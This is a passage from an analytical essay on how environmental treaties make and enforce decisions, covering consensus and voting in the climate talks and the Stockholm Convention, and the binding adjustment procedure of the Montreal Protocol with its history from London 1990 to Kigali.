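The UN climate talks are the usual comparison because they have no working vote. Their draft rules, modelled partly on those of the ozone treaties, included a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers objected in 1991, and governments have never adopted that rule. In 2009 the Copenhagen climate conference failed to reach consensus on adopting its main accord. The chair of the 2010 conference declared agreement over Bolivia's protests, and the chair of the 2012 conference did the same over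 Russia's. Russia responded in 2013 by blocking the agenda of one of the treaty's standing bodies for two weeks. Without a vote, a chair facing a lone objector could only let the decision fail or declare agreement anyway.

This history shows that consensus can break down badly, but it is weak evidence that a vote would have produced stronger climate policy. Industry found replacements for CFCs fairly quickly, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and the income of several governments. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who favours voting in the climate talks, told Grist that the lack of voting was not the main reason for the talks' poor results. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* also describes the lack of a two-thirds option as a weakness in the plastics negotiations, where 184 countries have struggled to agree. But those countries also disagree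 about what a treaty should do.

### The Stockholm Convention's vote on pentachlorophenol

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 allows a closer comparison. It restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and can travel far from where people use them. A committee of experts evaluates each candidate and recommends whether to add it to the treaty's lists. The governments then decide by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-quarters vote of those present and voting.

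Governments in the Stockholm Convention can vote on adding new chemicals if they fail to reach consensus, but they have no such option on most other matters of substance. According to the official report of the Convention's 2015 conference, they had left a proposed two-thirds rule for those matters in square brackets, as text not yet agreed, since their first meeting, and they put off the question again that year. Between 2009 and 2013 they added eleven chemicals without a vote. Over the same period they failed to agree on how to deal with countries that broke the rules, and they were still arguing about it in 2015, eleven years after the treaty took effect.

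The comparison supports the theory that the option to vote makes agreement easier even when nobody uses it. It doesn't prove the theory, because the subjects also differ. A new chemical may affect a handful of countries, which can ask for exemptions, whereas any government might one day face a compliance committee.

The 2015 conference considered three more listings that the experts had recommended, including pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative and pesticide. The experts wanted it in Annex A, the list of chemicals to be eliminated. India disputed their findings and asked for a delay. Near the end of the conference, India proposed listing it in Annex B instead, which restricts chemicals but permits some uses, and allowing at least ten more years of use on certain wood boards. The European Union and others refused to consider a new proposal so late.

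The conference president asked whether delegates would postpone the matter to the next conference. Switzerland instead asked whether they had exhausted every effort at consensus, and requested a vote. The meeting's rules, like those of the Montreal Protocol, left this point vague. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates resolved it by first voting on whether to vote, which they agreed to do by 91 to 1, with 8 abstentions. They then approved the listing, with an exemption for utility poles and their crossarms, by 90 to 2, with 8 abstentions. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally* gives 94 votes in favour, but the official report and the Bulletin both record 90. According to the Council of the European Union (2015), governments had never before voted on a listing under the Convention.

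The listing passed by a wide margin, but several delegations questioned the count. One abstained because nobody had established how many Parties were present. If only yes and no votes count, 92 Parties voted and the listing needed three-quarters of them, or 69, which it easily got. Including abstentions would have raised the threshold to 75, and the listing would still have passed. But the conference had accepted the credentials of 155 Parties, and three-quarters of those is 117, far more than voted for the listing. A treaty that relies on a vote in exceptional cases needs to define "present and voting" beforehand, because the losing side will examine the definition closely.

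Delegates also asked whether the proposal had gone out six months in advance, as the Stockholm Convention requires, and the Secretariat confirmed that it had. Another question was about the European Union, which voted on behalf of 26 member states. Under the ozone formula, if 26 of the 40 developed countries in the example belonged to such a bloc and voted together, they could block any adjustment, and their support would be enough for a majority among the developed countries.

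Governments voted on pentachlorophenol when a lone objector refused to settle, but the other two listings show that they may still prefer to make a concession. Russia opposed listing polychlorinated naphthalenes because its industry used them. It later proposed an exemption for that use, and the conference accepted the revised text without a vote. Some developing countries questioned the cost of controlling accidental releases of hexachlorobutadiene. The conference agreed to eliminate deliberate production and asked the experts to re-examine accidental releases, which Norway and Switzerland accepted only reluctantly.

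Russia and India both objected to listings that nearly everyone else wanted. Russia asked for a narrow exception that the others could accept, while India rejected the experts' conclusions and made a broader demand at the last minute. Their different results suggest that the threat of a vote limits the concessions an objector can get but doesn't rule them out. But the threat did not make India give way, and one meeting is not enough to tell how often it works on others.

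Calling a vote caused diplomatic friction even with 90 Parties in favour. China called consensus a fundamental principle and warned against making votes a habit. Russia, Egypt and Guatemala regretted that a vote had been necessary, and the president urged governments to return to consensus. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate was also sad about the vote, but said that a country should give adequate reasons for its dissent. Even when the rules permit a vote, a majority has good reason to hesitate before calling one if it expects to need the losing government's cooperation at the next meeting.

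Losing the vote had milder consequences for India than it would have had under the Montreal Protocol. A Party to the Stockholm Convention can refuse a new listing by giving notice within a year, or declare when it joins that no new listing will apply to it until it expressly accepts that listing. India made that declaration when it ratified in 2006, so the majority could outvote it on pentachlorophenol but could not oblige it to stop using the chemical.

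## Binding the countries that voted no

A Party to the Montreal Protocol that votes against an adjustment is still bound by it if it passes. Article 2(9)(d) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* makes adjustments "binding on all Parties". Article 18 forbids reservations, the declarations that states use to exclude part of a treaty when they join it. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, India could lawfully refuse the listing of pentachlorophenol.

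### Six months from the notice

As the Protocol's depositary, the UN Secretary-General keeps its official records and must notify all Parties "forthwith" after a meeting adopts an adjustment. The adjustment enters into force for every Party six months after this notice, unless the decision sets another date.

The Parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The depositary gave notice of them on 5 February 1996 in the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Most of the changes took effect on 5 August 1996, almost eight months after the meeting. The Parties had chosen 1 January 1997 for the adjustment to Annex E, which lists methyl bromide.

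The Vienna adjustments required developed countries to cut methyl bromide by 25 per cent in 2001 and 50 per cent in 2005, and to end its production and consumption in 2010, apart from exempted uses. Article 5 Parties were to freeze methyl bromide in 2002 and HCFCs in 2016, and to phase out HCFCs by 2040. An adjustment can therefore be in force for years before it requires anyone to use less of a chemical, and the Parties can change it again in that time, as they did in 1997 when they moved the end of methyl bromide in developed countries forward to 2005.

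The same 1997 meeting also adopted an amendment. The depositary announced the adjustments and the amendment in one notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997), but only the amendment needed ratification to take effect.

### Consent in advance, or law without consent

International law normally leaves a state free to refuse changes to a treaty it has joined. The default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is separate from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) explains that the parties to a treaty must adopt an amendment unanimously, or by a two-thirds majority if they vote at an international conference. Even then, the amendment applies only to the states that accept it.

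Lawyers can reconcile the adjustment clause with this rule by treating a state's decision to join the Protocol as consent to any later adjustments. The clause was in the treaty from the start, and a government that disliked it could stay out. States that joined after an adjustment accepted it directly, because Article 17 requires new parties to take on the limits already in force, subject to the special terms for developing countries. South Sudan, for example, joined in 2012, after six of the seven rounds of adjustments, so only the 2018 round depended on its advance consent.

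Others would call this law-making without consent, since agreeing to a procedure is different from agreeing to the rules it produces. Bélanger and Morin say scholars are divided over such powers. Some fear that states, particularly those with few diplomats, will be bound by obligations they never accepted. Others, including Andrew Guzman in *Against Consent*, welcome a way to make rules without unanimous agreement.

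The CFC phase-out illustrates the objection that advance consent cannot cover unforeseen burdens. A government that ratified the Protocol in 1988 could have known that the Parties had the power to turn its 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out, but it could not have known whether industry would have replacements ready in time.

The power to make adjustments covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. The Parties can adjust the amounts allowed, the dates and the figures they use to compare how much damage different chemicals do. To add a chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. So although adjustments bind "all Parties", a country that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment has no HFC limits for an adjustment to tighten.

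The restriction to listed chemicals limits the burden, because the Parties can demand at most a complete end to a chemical's production and consumption. A government deciding whether to join could consider what losing each chemical would cost, but it could not know the date, which largely determines that cost. Article 5 Parties that accepted the first controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide faced even more uncertainty, because the treaty left the Parties to set developing countries' schedules later, by adjustment. The Vienna meeting set them less than a month before the treaty's deadline of 1 January 1996.

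Advance consent is still the better explanation of why adjustments are legally binding. States often agree to accept decisions before knowing their content, and here they agreed to a defined power over a known list of substances. The objection is stronger as a warning about how far such a power can extend. It would apply with more force to a power to end an AI monopoly, because no government could list the consequences in advance.

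### How rare the clause is

Bélanger and Morin surveyed 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. They found 491 amendment procedures in 335 of them and sorted nearly all into four types according to how much control each state keeps.

| Type of procedure | Can one state block the change for everyone? | Can it stay in the treaty without accepting the change? | Number |
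|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | Not needed, since nothing changes without its consent | 166 |
| Soft veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes | 100 |
| Soft majority | No | Yes | 193 |
| Hard majority | No | No, or only by being bound against its will | 30 |

Only 30 of the procedures, or 6 per cent, are hard majorities, and 14 of them treat a state that refuses an amendment as having left the treaty. The other 16 can bind a state that has neither accepted the change nor withdrawn. Most of these 16 cover minor matters or protect the states with the most at stake. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone only if the amendment creates no new obligations. An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 can bind an unwilling state, but each of the original parties, the nuclear powers that negotiated the treaty, has a veto.

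A few treaties do give a majority power over important obligations. The survey's examples include the African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty and the Abidjan Convention on the marine environment of West and Central Africa. Their members had never amended any of them. The ozone adjustment clause, which Bélanger and Morin do not discuss, also gives a majority this power, but the Parties have used it at seven meetings.

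Most treaties that permit majority decisions protect the minority by letting it opt out, but members then end up with different obligations. Of 20 chemicals added to the Stockholm Convention's original list, Australia had accepted none at the time of the survey, India eight and China eleven. Under Montreal Protocol adjustments, Parties that have accepted controls on the same chemical have the same obligations, except that developed and developing countries follow different schedules.

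The survey also found that treaties that included the United States or Russia were more likely to have hard vetoes. Bélanger and Morin suggest that powerful states dislike agreements that others can change without them. Both countries nevertheless joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988. The voting rule still counted consumption then, so they had more protection against an unwelcome adjustment than the present rule gives them.

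### How an adjustment reaches American companies

An adjustment binds governments, which then have to impose it on the companies that make, import or use the chemical. The United States does this through the Clean Air Act. When Congress wrote the Protocol into that law in 1990, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". Congress thus accepted future adjustments as part of the Protocol without asking to approve each one.

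Other provisions connect the definition to the phase-out schedules. Section 606 of the Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up its schedule if the Parties adopt a faster one. Under Section 614, the stricter rule prevails if the Act and the Protocol conflict. The EPA still has to issue regulations, but it does not need a new statute each time the Parties bring a deadline forward.

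Congress can also break this connection. After the Parties moved the methyl bromide deadline to 2005, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the Parties had later brought the deadline forward again, the treaty would have bound the United States to the earlier date, but the EPA would probably have needed new authority from Congress to enforce it.

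### The decision an American court would not enforce

A dispute over methyl bromide also led a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to consider the legal status of the Parties' ordinary decisions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Protocol allows production to continue after the phase-out for uses that the Parties agree are critical. For 2005, the United States requested about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The Parties deadlocked in November 2003, then approved 8,942 tonnes at an extraordinary meeting the following March. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

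Under an earlier decision, a country with such an approval was supposed to allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their needs. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, let other users draw on the stocks, and did not publish their size. Evidence suggested the stockpile was at least as big as the American allocation for the year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had violated the Parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act.

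The court initially dismissed the case because it considered the risk to NRDC's members trivial. On rehearing, it looked at lifetime rather than annual risk and inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule. That gave NRDC the right to sue, but NRDC lost on the merits. The court held that the Parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The EPA's rule would therefore stand even if it contradicted those decisions.

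Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, described the exemption clause as an "agreement to agree". The Protocol left the Parties to settle the terms of the exemption later, and nothing in it suggested that American courts would enforce those terms. He compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed at a meeting to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think this had changed American traffic law. Treating the Parties' later decisions as law could mean that Congress had handed its powers to an international body, or had allowed others to amend a treaty without the President and the Senate. The court avoided deciding whether the Constitution permits this by reading the Act as not giving those decisions the force of law.

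The D.C. Circuit did not rule on adjustments. Both sides agreed that the decisions in dispute were not adjustments. Adjustments have a stronger claim to be enforceable because the Protocol expressly makes them binding and Congress included them by name in the Act's definition of the Protocol. But a company challenging a future adjustment could argue that Congress had no power to adopt, in advance, rules that foreign governments would help to write. Because the Act names adjustments, a court could not easily avoid this constitutional question by interpreting the Act to exclude them.

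In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". It did not settle whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal whose authority the United States has accepted. He also distinguished the Parties' decisions, which filled a gap in the treaty, from later agreements that help explain an ambiguous term.

The ruling also could not release the United States from its obligations to other governments. The court described the decisions as political commitments to be enforced through negotiation, and noted that the Parties had not started the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States over the EPA's rule. If a national court refused to apply an adjustment, the adjustment would still bind the country internationally, and the other Parties would have to find a way to make the country comply.

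### Leaving takes longer than losing

A government that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the Protocol. Under Article 19, it may give notice at least four years after taking on the treaty's first CFC limits. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the government chooses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 19* also reproduces the original version, which had separate terms for developing countries, whereas the present rule is the same for all Parties.

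A Party must give a year's notice to withdraw, which is longer than the six months it usually takes for an adjustment to take effect. If a Party had given notice on the day after the 1995 vote, the main adjustments would have bound it for about four months before it could leave. This would have had little effect, since the first new cuts in methyl bromide were more than four years away. A dissenter usually has time to leave before the new limits affect its industry, but it must leave the whole treaty, not just the rules on a single chemical.

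No Party appears ever to have withdrawn. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, which has a column for withdrawals, showed none in July 2026. Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia stopped being Parties only because they broke up, and their successor states are Parties today.

### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

Leaving would cut a country off from most lawful trade in the controlled chemicals. Article 4 required Parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-Parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and it applies similar bans to other groups of chemicals. The bans on HFC trade begin when the paragraphs covering them take effect. Parties must also discourage exports to non-Parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not subsidise exports to them of equipment that would help produce the chemicals. Article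 4 also has rules on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

These restrictions have become more powerful as membership has grown. Countries outside the treaty could once trade with one another, but every UN member has now joined, so a country that left would have almost nobody to trade with. The Parties may exempt a non-Party if their meeting finds that it complies fully with the limits and has supplied the data to prove it. A government that left could therefore keep its trade only by continuing to obey the limits.

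The bans would hurt an importer more than a large producer that could supply its own market. They also matter less for CFCs than they once did, because little lawful trade in CFCs remains. For chemicals still in wide use, the bans remain a serious threat, especially to manufacturers that export equipment.

Article 5 Parties that withdrew would also lose support from the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into the fund and would save their contributions by withdrawing, so it gives them no comparable reason to stay.

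The promise of money also gives developing countries some protection against an adjustment they cannot afford. Under Article 5, their ability to comply depends on finance and access to technology. If either falls short, a country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations. The other Parties may not use the non-compliance procedure against it before their next meeting decides what to do. The adjustment still binds the country, but donors are partly responsible for the consequences if it fails to comply.

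### Staying in the treaty without complying

A government might prefer to remain a Party and exceed the new limit. Article 7 requires every Party to report its production, imports and exports each year. This makes a large breach harder to hide, although the system relies heavily on honest reporting. An Implementation Committee of ten Parties examines cases of non-compliance and recommends a response. The Parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including those on trade and finance.

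The procedure puts more pressure on a country that wants assistance or needs imports than on one that can do without both. It also depends on the other Parties' willingness to act. They took no action against the United States over its methyl bromide rule, although they may have accepted the American interpretation of their decision rather than been afraid to challenge it.

The absence of withdrawals is weaker evidence that the binding clause works than it seems, because the Parties have probably made every adjustment by consensus. Governments have often accepted limits they disliked, but none is known to have voted against an adjustment, lost, and then obeyed it. They may have complied out of respect for the law, for fear of losing trade or money, or because they had agreed to the limits, and their record does not show which.

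The clause makes a dissenter's refusal a breach of the treaty. Whether the dissenter complies depends mostly on what it would lose by refusing. The threat of losing trade and funding would probably be enough to keep in a developing country that imports its chemicals and receives money from the fund. A large developed country that produces the chemicals has less to fear from either loss. If it lost a vote on a chemical that mattered to its economy, it would remain legally bound for a year after giving notice of withdrawal. After that, the other Parties would have little besides trade restrictions and diplomatic pressure to change its mind.

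## What the procedure has produced, and where it has stalled

The Parties have adjusted the Protocol's limits at seven meetings, beginning in London in 1990 and most recently in Quito in 2018. The same seven appear in UNEP's list and in the heading of a consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), and the Ozone Secretariat mentions no new adjustment in its summary of the November 2026 meeting. The Parties also adopted amendments at four of the seven meetings. Writers often use "the London Amendments" to mean both the adjustments, which bound every Party, and the amendments, which bound only the governments that ratified them.

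The table lists the main changes. Dates apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted, and "zero" still allows uses that the Parties exempt.

| Meeting | Chemicals | Old limit | New limit | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs | 50% cut by 1999 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997, zero in 2000 | Consensus |
| London, 1990 | Halons | Freeze | 50% cut in 1995, zero in 2000 | Consensus |
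| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | Zero in 2000 | 75% cut in 1994, zero in 1996 | Consensus |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons | Zero in 2000 | Zero in 1994 | Consensus |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Carbon tetrachloride; methyl chloroform | Zero in 2000; zero in 2005 | Zero in 1996 for both | Consensus |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide | Freeze | 25% cut in 2001, 50% in 2005, zero in 2010 | Consensus |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs and methyl bromide in Article 5 Parties | None | HCFCs: freeze in 2016, zero in 2040. Methyl bromide: freeze in 2002 | Consensus |
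| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide | Zero in 2010 | 25% cut in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003, zero in 2005 | Consensus |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide in Article 5 Parties | Freeze in 2002 | 20% cut in 2005, zero in 2015 | Consensus |
| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs, halons and methyl bromide that developed countries make for Article 5 Parties | An allowance with no end date | Cuts in steps to zero in 2010 (methyl bromide: 2015) | Consensus |
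| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | Zero in 2030 | 75% cut in 2010, 90% in 2015, zero in 2020 | Consensus |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs in Article 5 Parties | Freeze in 2016, zero in 2040 | Freeze in 2013, zero in 2030 | Consensus |
| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs | From 2020, a small allowance for servicing cooling equipment | The same allowance, with three more permitted uses | Probably consensus |

Some smaller changes concerned only the accounting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, for example, lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential, its weight in a country's total, from 0.7 to 0.6. The adjustment texts use the same wording, that the Parties act "on the basis of" the Article 6 assessments, but do not repeat any of the panels' findings, so a reader cannot tell from them which finding justified which date.

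### London, 1990: from a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

The governments that signed the Protocol in 1987 assumed that its limits would prevent significant further ozone loss. By 1989, when the panels published their first reports, losses over Antarctica and beyond had disproved this. Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, recounts that the new evidence pointed to ending the use of all the controlled chemicals and extending the treaty to other chemicals.

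Most governments came to London in June 1990 agreeing that they should go further, but they still had to settle the dates and the money. The 1987 text promised developing countries help in general terms but set up no way of providing it. Malaysia had called the treaty "inequitable", and India and China had expressed strong reservations.

In 1990, the Parties agreed to phase out CFCs and halons in developed countries by 2000. Developing countries covered by Article 5 had ten years longer, so the United Nations text of the adjustment lets developed countries keep producing for them after the phase-out, up to 15 per cent of their own 1986 output. The Parties set no end date for this allowance until their 1999 meeting in Beijing.

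The Parties paired the phase-out with funding, but the binding adjustment procedure could deliver only the phase-out. They created the Multilateral Fund through an amendment that also added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the treaty. They gave developed countries and Article 5 Parties seven seats each on the fund's executive committee.

### Copenhagen, 1992: four years off the deadline

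The general review clause of 1987 left open whether limits should become tighter or looser. In London the Parties added a clause requiring a review of the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. A government that wanted to keep the 2000 deadline would have had to argue against a goal it had already accepted.

In Copenhagen that November, the Parties brought the end of CFCs forward by four years and the end of halons by six. They also moved the deadline for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that the earlier CFC date came with a new exception for uses that the Parties agree are essential. The London schedule had contained such an exception for halons but not for CFCs.

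The exception made it easier to accept a deadline that a few users could not meet. Asthma inhalers were among the last essential uses. In 2007, eleven years after the deadline, the Parties still approved 694 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers made in the United States, Russia and the European Union.

### Montreal, 2007: faster cuts in HCFCs

Governments had always regarded HCFCs as a temporary replacement for CFCs, but they had given developing countries until 2040 to stop using them. In China and India, production and use of HCFCs were growing much as they once had for CFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007) reports that developing countries strongly opposed an earlier phase-out when the idea first came up, around 2001.

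The panels gave supporters of faster cuts new arguments in 2006. In a decision that year, reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties noted with concern that atmospheric chlorine would return to its pre-1980 level 10 to 15 years later than scientists had thought. TEAP's 2006 assessment found economical and environmentally sound alternatives for most uses of HCFCs. The Parties also asked TEAP to work out what an earlier phase-out would achieve.

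Governments submitted their proposals before the detailed study came out. The American government's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* lists six: one from the United States, one from Argentina and Brazil, one from Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, and one each from Mauritania, Mauritius and Micronesia. Under the six-month rule, these had to go out by about mid-March for a meeting in September. They could draw on the 2006 assessments, but the detailed study, TEAP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007), is dated August, only a month before the Parties had to decide.

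The *HCFC Phase Out Briefing* (2007) from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, summarised TEAP's estimates. Ending HCFCs 15 years early would save 468,000 tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Adding practical measures, such as repairing leaks and dealing with the gas in scrapped equipment, would raise the saving to almost 1.25 million tonnes and bring the ozone layer's recovery forward by as much as 7.1 years.

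TEAP could not tell the meeting how much this would cost. Lambert Kuijpers, a co-chair of the task force, said it had not examined the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives, and the chair of the Multilateral Fund's committee reported that the fund had no guidelines yet for costing HCFC projects. TEAP co-chair Stephen Andersen nevertheless told delegates that the panel recommended a faster phase-out. That recommendation goes beyond the policy-neutral role in TEAP's current terms of reference, which date from 2012.

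Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic because Asian cities were growing quickly and needed more cooling. Japan argued that controlling leaks would do as much good. China said it lacked alternative technology, and the European Community replied that alternatives existed for most uses. After an open discussion, a smaller group of governments negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday, with the fund and TEAP available to answer questions.

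Much of the bargaining concerned the baseline, the level of use from which developing countries would measure their cuts. Because HCFC use was rising every year, a later baseline meant a larger allowance. The United States suggested 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. The group settled on 2009–2010, and developing countries accepted larger cuts in return.

Brazil and Argentina had insisted on a legal link between the new schedule and the money to meet it. In the decision accompanying the adjustment, the Parties agreed that the fund's resources would be "stable and sufficient" to cover the agreed costs. They also told the fund to change its eligibility rules on factories built after 1995 and on second conversions, in which a company that has already switched from one controlled chemical to another must switch again. China, the largest producer and the main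 opponent, accepted the deal after securing commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Russia, which could not draw on the fund, complained that the schedule would be difficult but did not block it.

*Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, describes this as a consensus of 191 Parties. Only 160 attended, so the adjustment also bound 31 absent Parties. The American government expected the new schedule to reduce HCFC emissions between 2010 and 2040 by 47 per cent, and by about 58 per cent in developing countries.

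### Whether the experts were too cautious or too hopeful

Early forecasts of ozone loss and recovery were too optimistic, which made the existing limits look more adequate than they were. The 1987 models underestimated how fast ozone was disappearing, and in their 2006 assessment, scientists put recovery 10 to 15 years later than they had previously expected.

For most uses of CFCs, expectations of how quickly industry could change were too cautious. In London, governments set 2000 as the date for ending CFC use, and they later moved it forward to 1996. They kept to the 1996 deadline apart from small exemptions, which suggests that the London date was at least four years later than it needed to be. These dates are only indirect evidence about the panels, because governments chose them and also considered costs and politics.

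TEAP was also cautious about developing countries, where Andersen said in 2007 that refrigeration would probably depend on CFCs and HCFCs for some time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* records that all Parties had phased out CFCs by 2010. Andersen may have been right about the equipment, since old refrigerators could still run on recycled gas. But the supply of new CFCs ended sooner than the forecast suggested.

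The 2007 HCFC schedule has proved close to what industry in developed countries could manage. It allowed these countries to use 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year from 2020 to 2030 for servicing old cooling equipment. In 2018, after TEAP reported a continuing need for HCFCs, the Parties added more permitted uses but kept the allowance at 0.5 per cent (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/2*). They also allowed separate exemptions for essential uses, so the total could be slightly higher.

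Aviation shows the opposite error. Developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, but airlines still rely on old stocks. In October 2026, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) listed aviation fire suppression among the uses without fully viable alternatives. Ending production was much easier than ending use. An expert in 1992 could have correctly predicted that the world would manage without new halon and still been badly wrong to expect a replacement for aircraft soon.

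Forecasts of the climate benefit from the 2007 adjustment varied more than threefold. The American government's figure was up to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the law journal's was 16 billion, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin quoted estimates of 18 to 30 billion. The benefit depended on what replaced HCFCs. Environmental groups warned at the meeting that companies might choose HFCs, and many later did.

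Forecasts tended to be too cautious where many companies competed to supply a replacement, as in refrigeration and foams, and too hopeful where users needed a specialised product with a small market. Their accuracy is also hard to judge, because a limit changes what is feasible. A firm that expects a ban in four years will spend more on finding a substitute than one that expects to keep selling the old chemical, so a cautious forecast may help make itself true if it leads governments to set a late deadline.

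### Methyl bromide: a deadline with large exemptions

The methyl bromide ban in developed countries took effect on 1 January 2005, except for critical uses, which are those with no technically or economically feasible alternative. Governments nominate the uses, the methyl bromide committee evaluates them and recommends a quantity, and the Parties decide. Growers of strawberries, tomatoes, cucumbers and aubergines said that the alternatives were not ready or cost too much.

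The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the deadlock over the first exemptions, in Nairobi in November 2003, extended to four items on methyl bromide. The next regular meeting would not end until 26 November 2004, which would have left growers and manufacturers about five weeks to prepare for the phase-out. The Parties therefore called the Protocol's first extraordinary meeting, for 24 to 26 March 2004 in Montreal.

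The parties compromised there by setting two limits. One capped each country's total critical use, and the other capped new production for that use at 30 per cent of the country's 1991 baseline, with the rest to come from stocks. The United States received an exemption for 8,942 of the roughly 10,000 tonnes it had requested. Its limit of 7,659 tonnes for new production implies a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes, so the full exemption was 35 per cent of the 1991 level.

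The ban started poorly. Under the 1997 schedule, the limit for 2003 and 2004 was already 30 per cent of the 1991 level. In 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States could produce and import as much new methyl bromide as in 2004. Developed countries together were allowed more than 16,000 tonnes that year, according to a UNEP press release, and more than half of that went to the United States.

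The rules put the countries seeking exemptions in a weak position, because without an agreement the ban would have applied in full. Yet the United States, the largest user, received nearly everything it wanted. Opponents may have feared that it would ignore a refusal, or they may have accepted that some growers had no alternative. The exemptions covered only one year, and the Parties failed to complete those for 2006 at their next regular meeting. They had to hold a second extraordinary meeting, in July 2005, where they also agreed that governments must report their stocks.

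The Parties did not always follow the experts' recommendations. At the 2006 meeting, every Party that challenged the methyl bromide committee's figures received more than the committee had recommended for some uses. In 2007, the large users received less in total than the committee had recommended. The United States accepted 3,962 tonnes for 2009, a fifth less than it had requested.

| Year of use | Exemptions for all developed countries |
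|---|---|
| 2005 | Over 16,000 tonnes |
| 2007 | Over 9,100 tonnes |
| 2008 | About 7,500 tonnes |
| 2009 | About 4,400 tonnes |

The total fell by nearly three-quarters in four years. The deadline was based on too hopeful a view of alternatives, but it forced users to justify their needs to experts and other governments every year, and to ask for less as alternatives spread. If growers managed in 2009 with less than the committee had recommended, the committee had by then become too cautious. Growers may also have had stocks to draw on. In 2007, delegates complained that up to 40 per cent of stocks were going to uses that nobody had approved as critical.

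Resistance to an adjustment can continue after the Parties adopt it. The text that set the 2005 deadline also let the United States ask for exceptions every year, so it did not have to defeat the deadline.

### HFCs: seven years to an amendment

HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the Parties could not limit them by an adjustment and had to amend the treaty instead. The decision adopting the limits, in the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), cites the Vienna Convention's rules for amendments. Outvoting the opponents would have achieved little, because they could have declined to ratify the amendment.

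Parties also disagreed about whether HFCs belonged in the treaty, since they do not destroy ozone. At the 2007 meeting, the European Community, India and Indonesia argued that the UN climate talks were the proper place to deal with the warming effects of phasing out HCFCs. The United States preferred to act through the Protocol, and some observers suspected that it wanted to draw attention away from the climate talks. Supporters of including HFCs eventually relied on the Vienna Convention's duty to prevent harm from changes to the ozone layer, which extends to changes in the climate that affect it.

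Governments began proposing HFC limits in 2009, at an awkward time for developing countries. Only two years earlier, these countries had agreed to give up HCFCs sooner, and HFCs were the most readily available replacement. A company that had just bought HFC equipment might soon have to replace it. Kuwait had asked in 2007 for a study of which alternatives worked in difficult climates, but TEAP had barely begun to answer.

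To overcome these objections, the Parties divided developing countries into two groups and gave both later deadlines than developed countries. Developed countries started limiting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries had to start in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have until 2028. No group has to give up HFCs completely, because substitutes did not exist for every use. The final cuts are 85 per cent by 2036 for developed countries, 80 per cent by 2045 for most developing countries and 85 per cent by 2047 for the later group.

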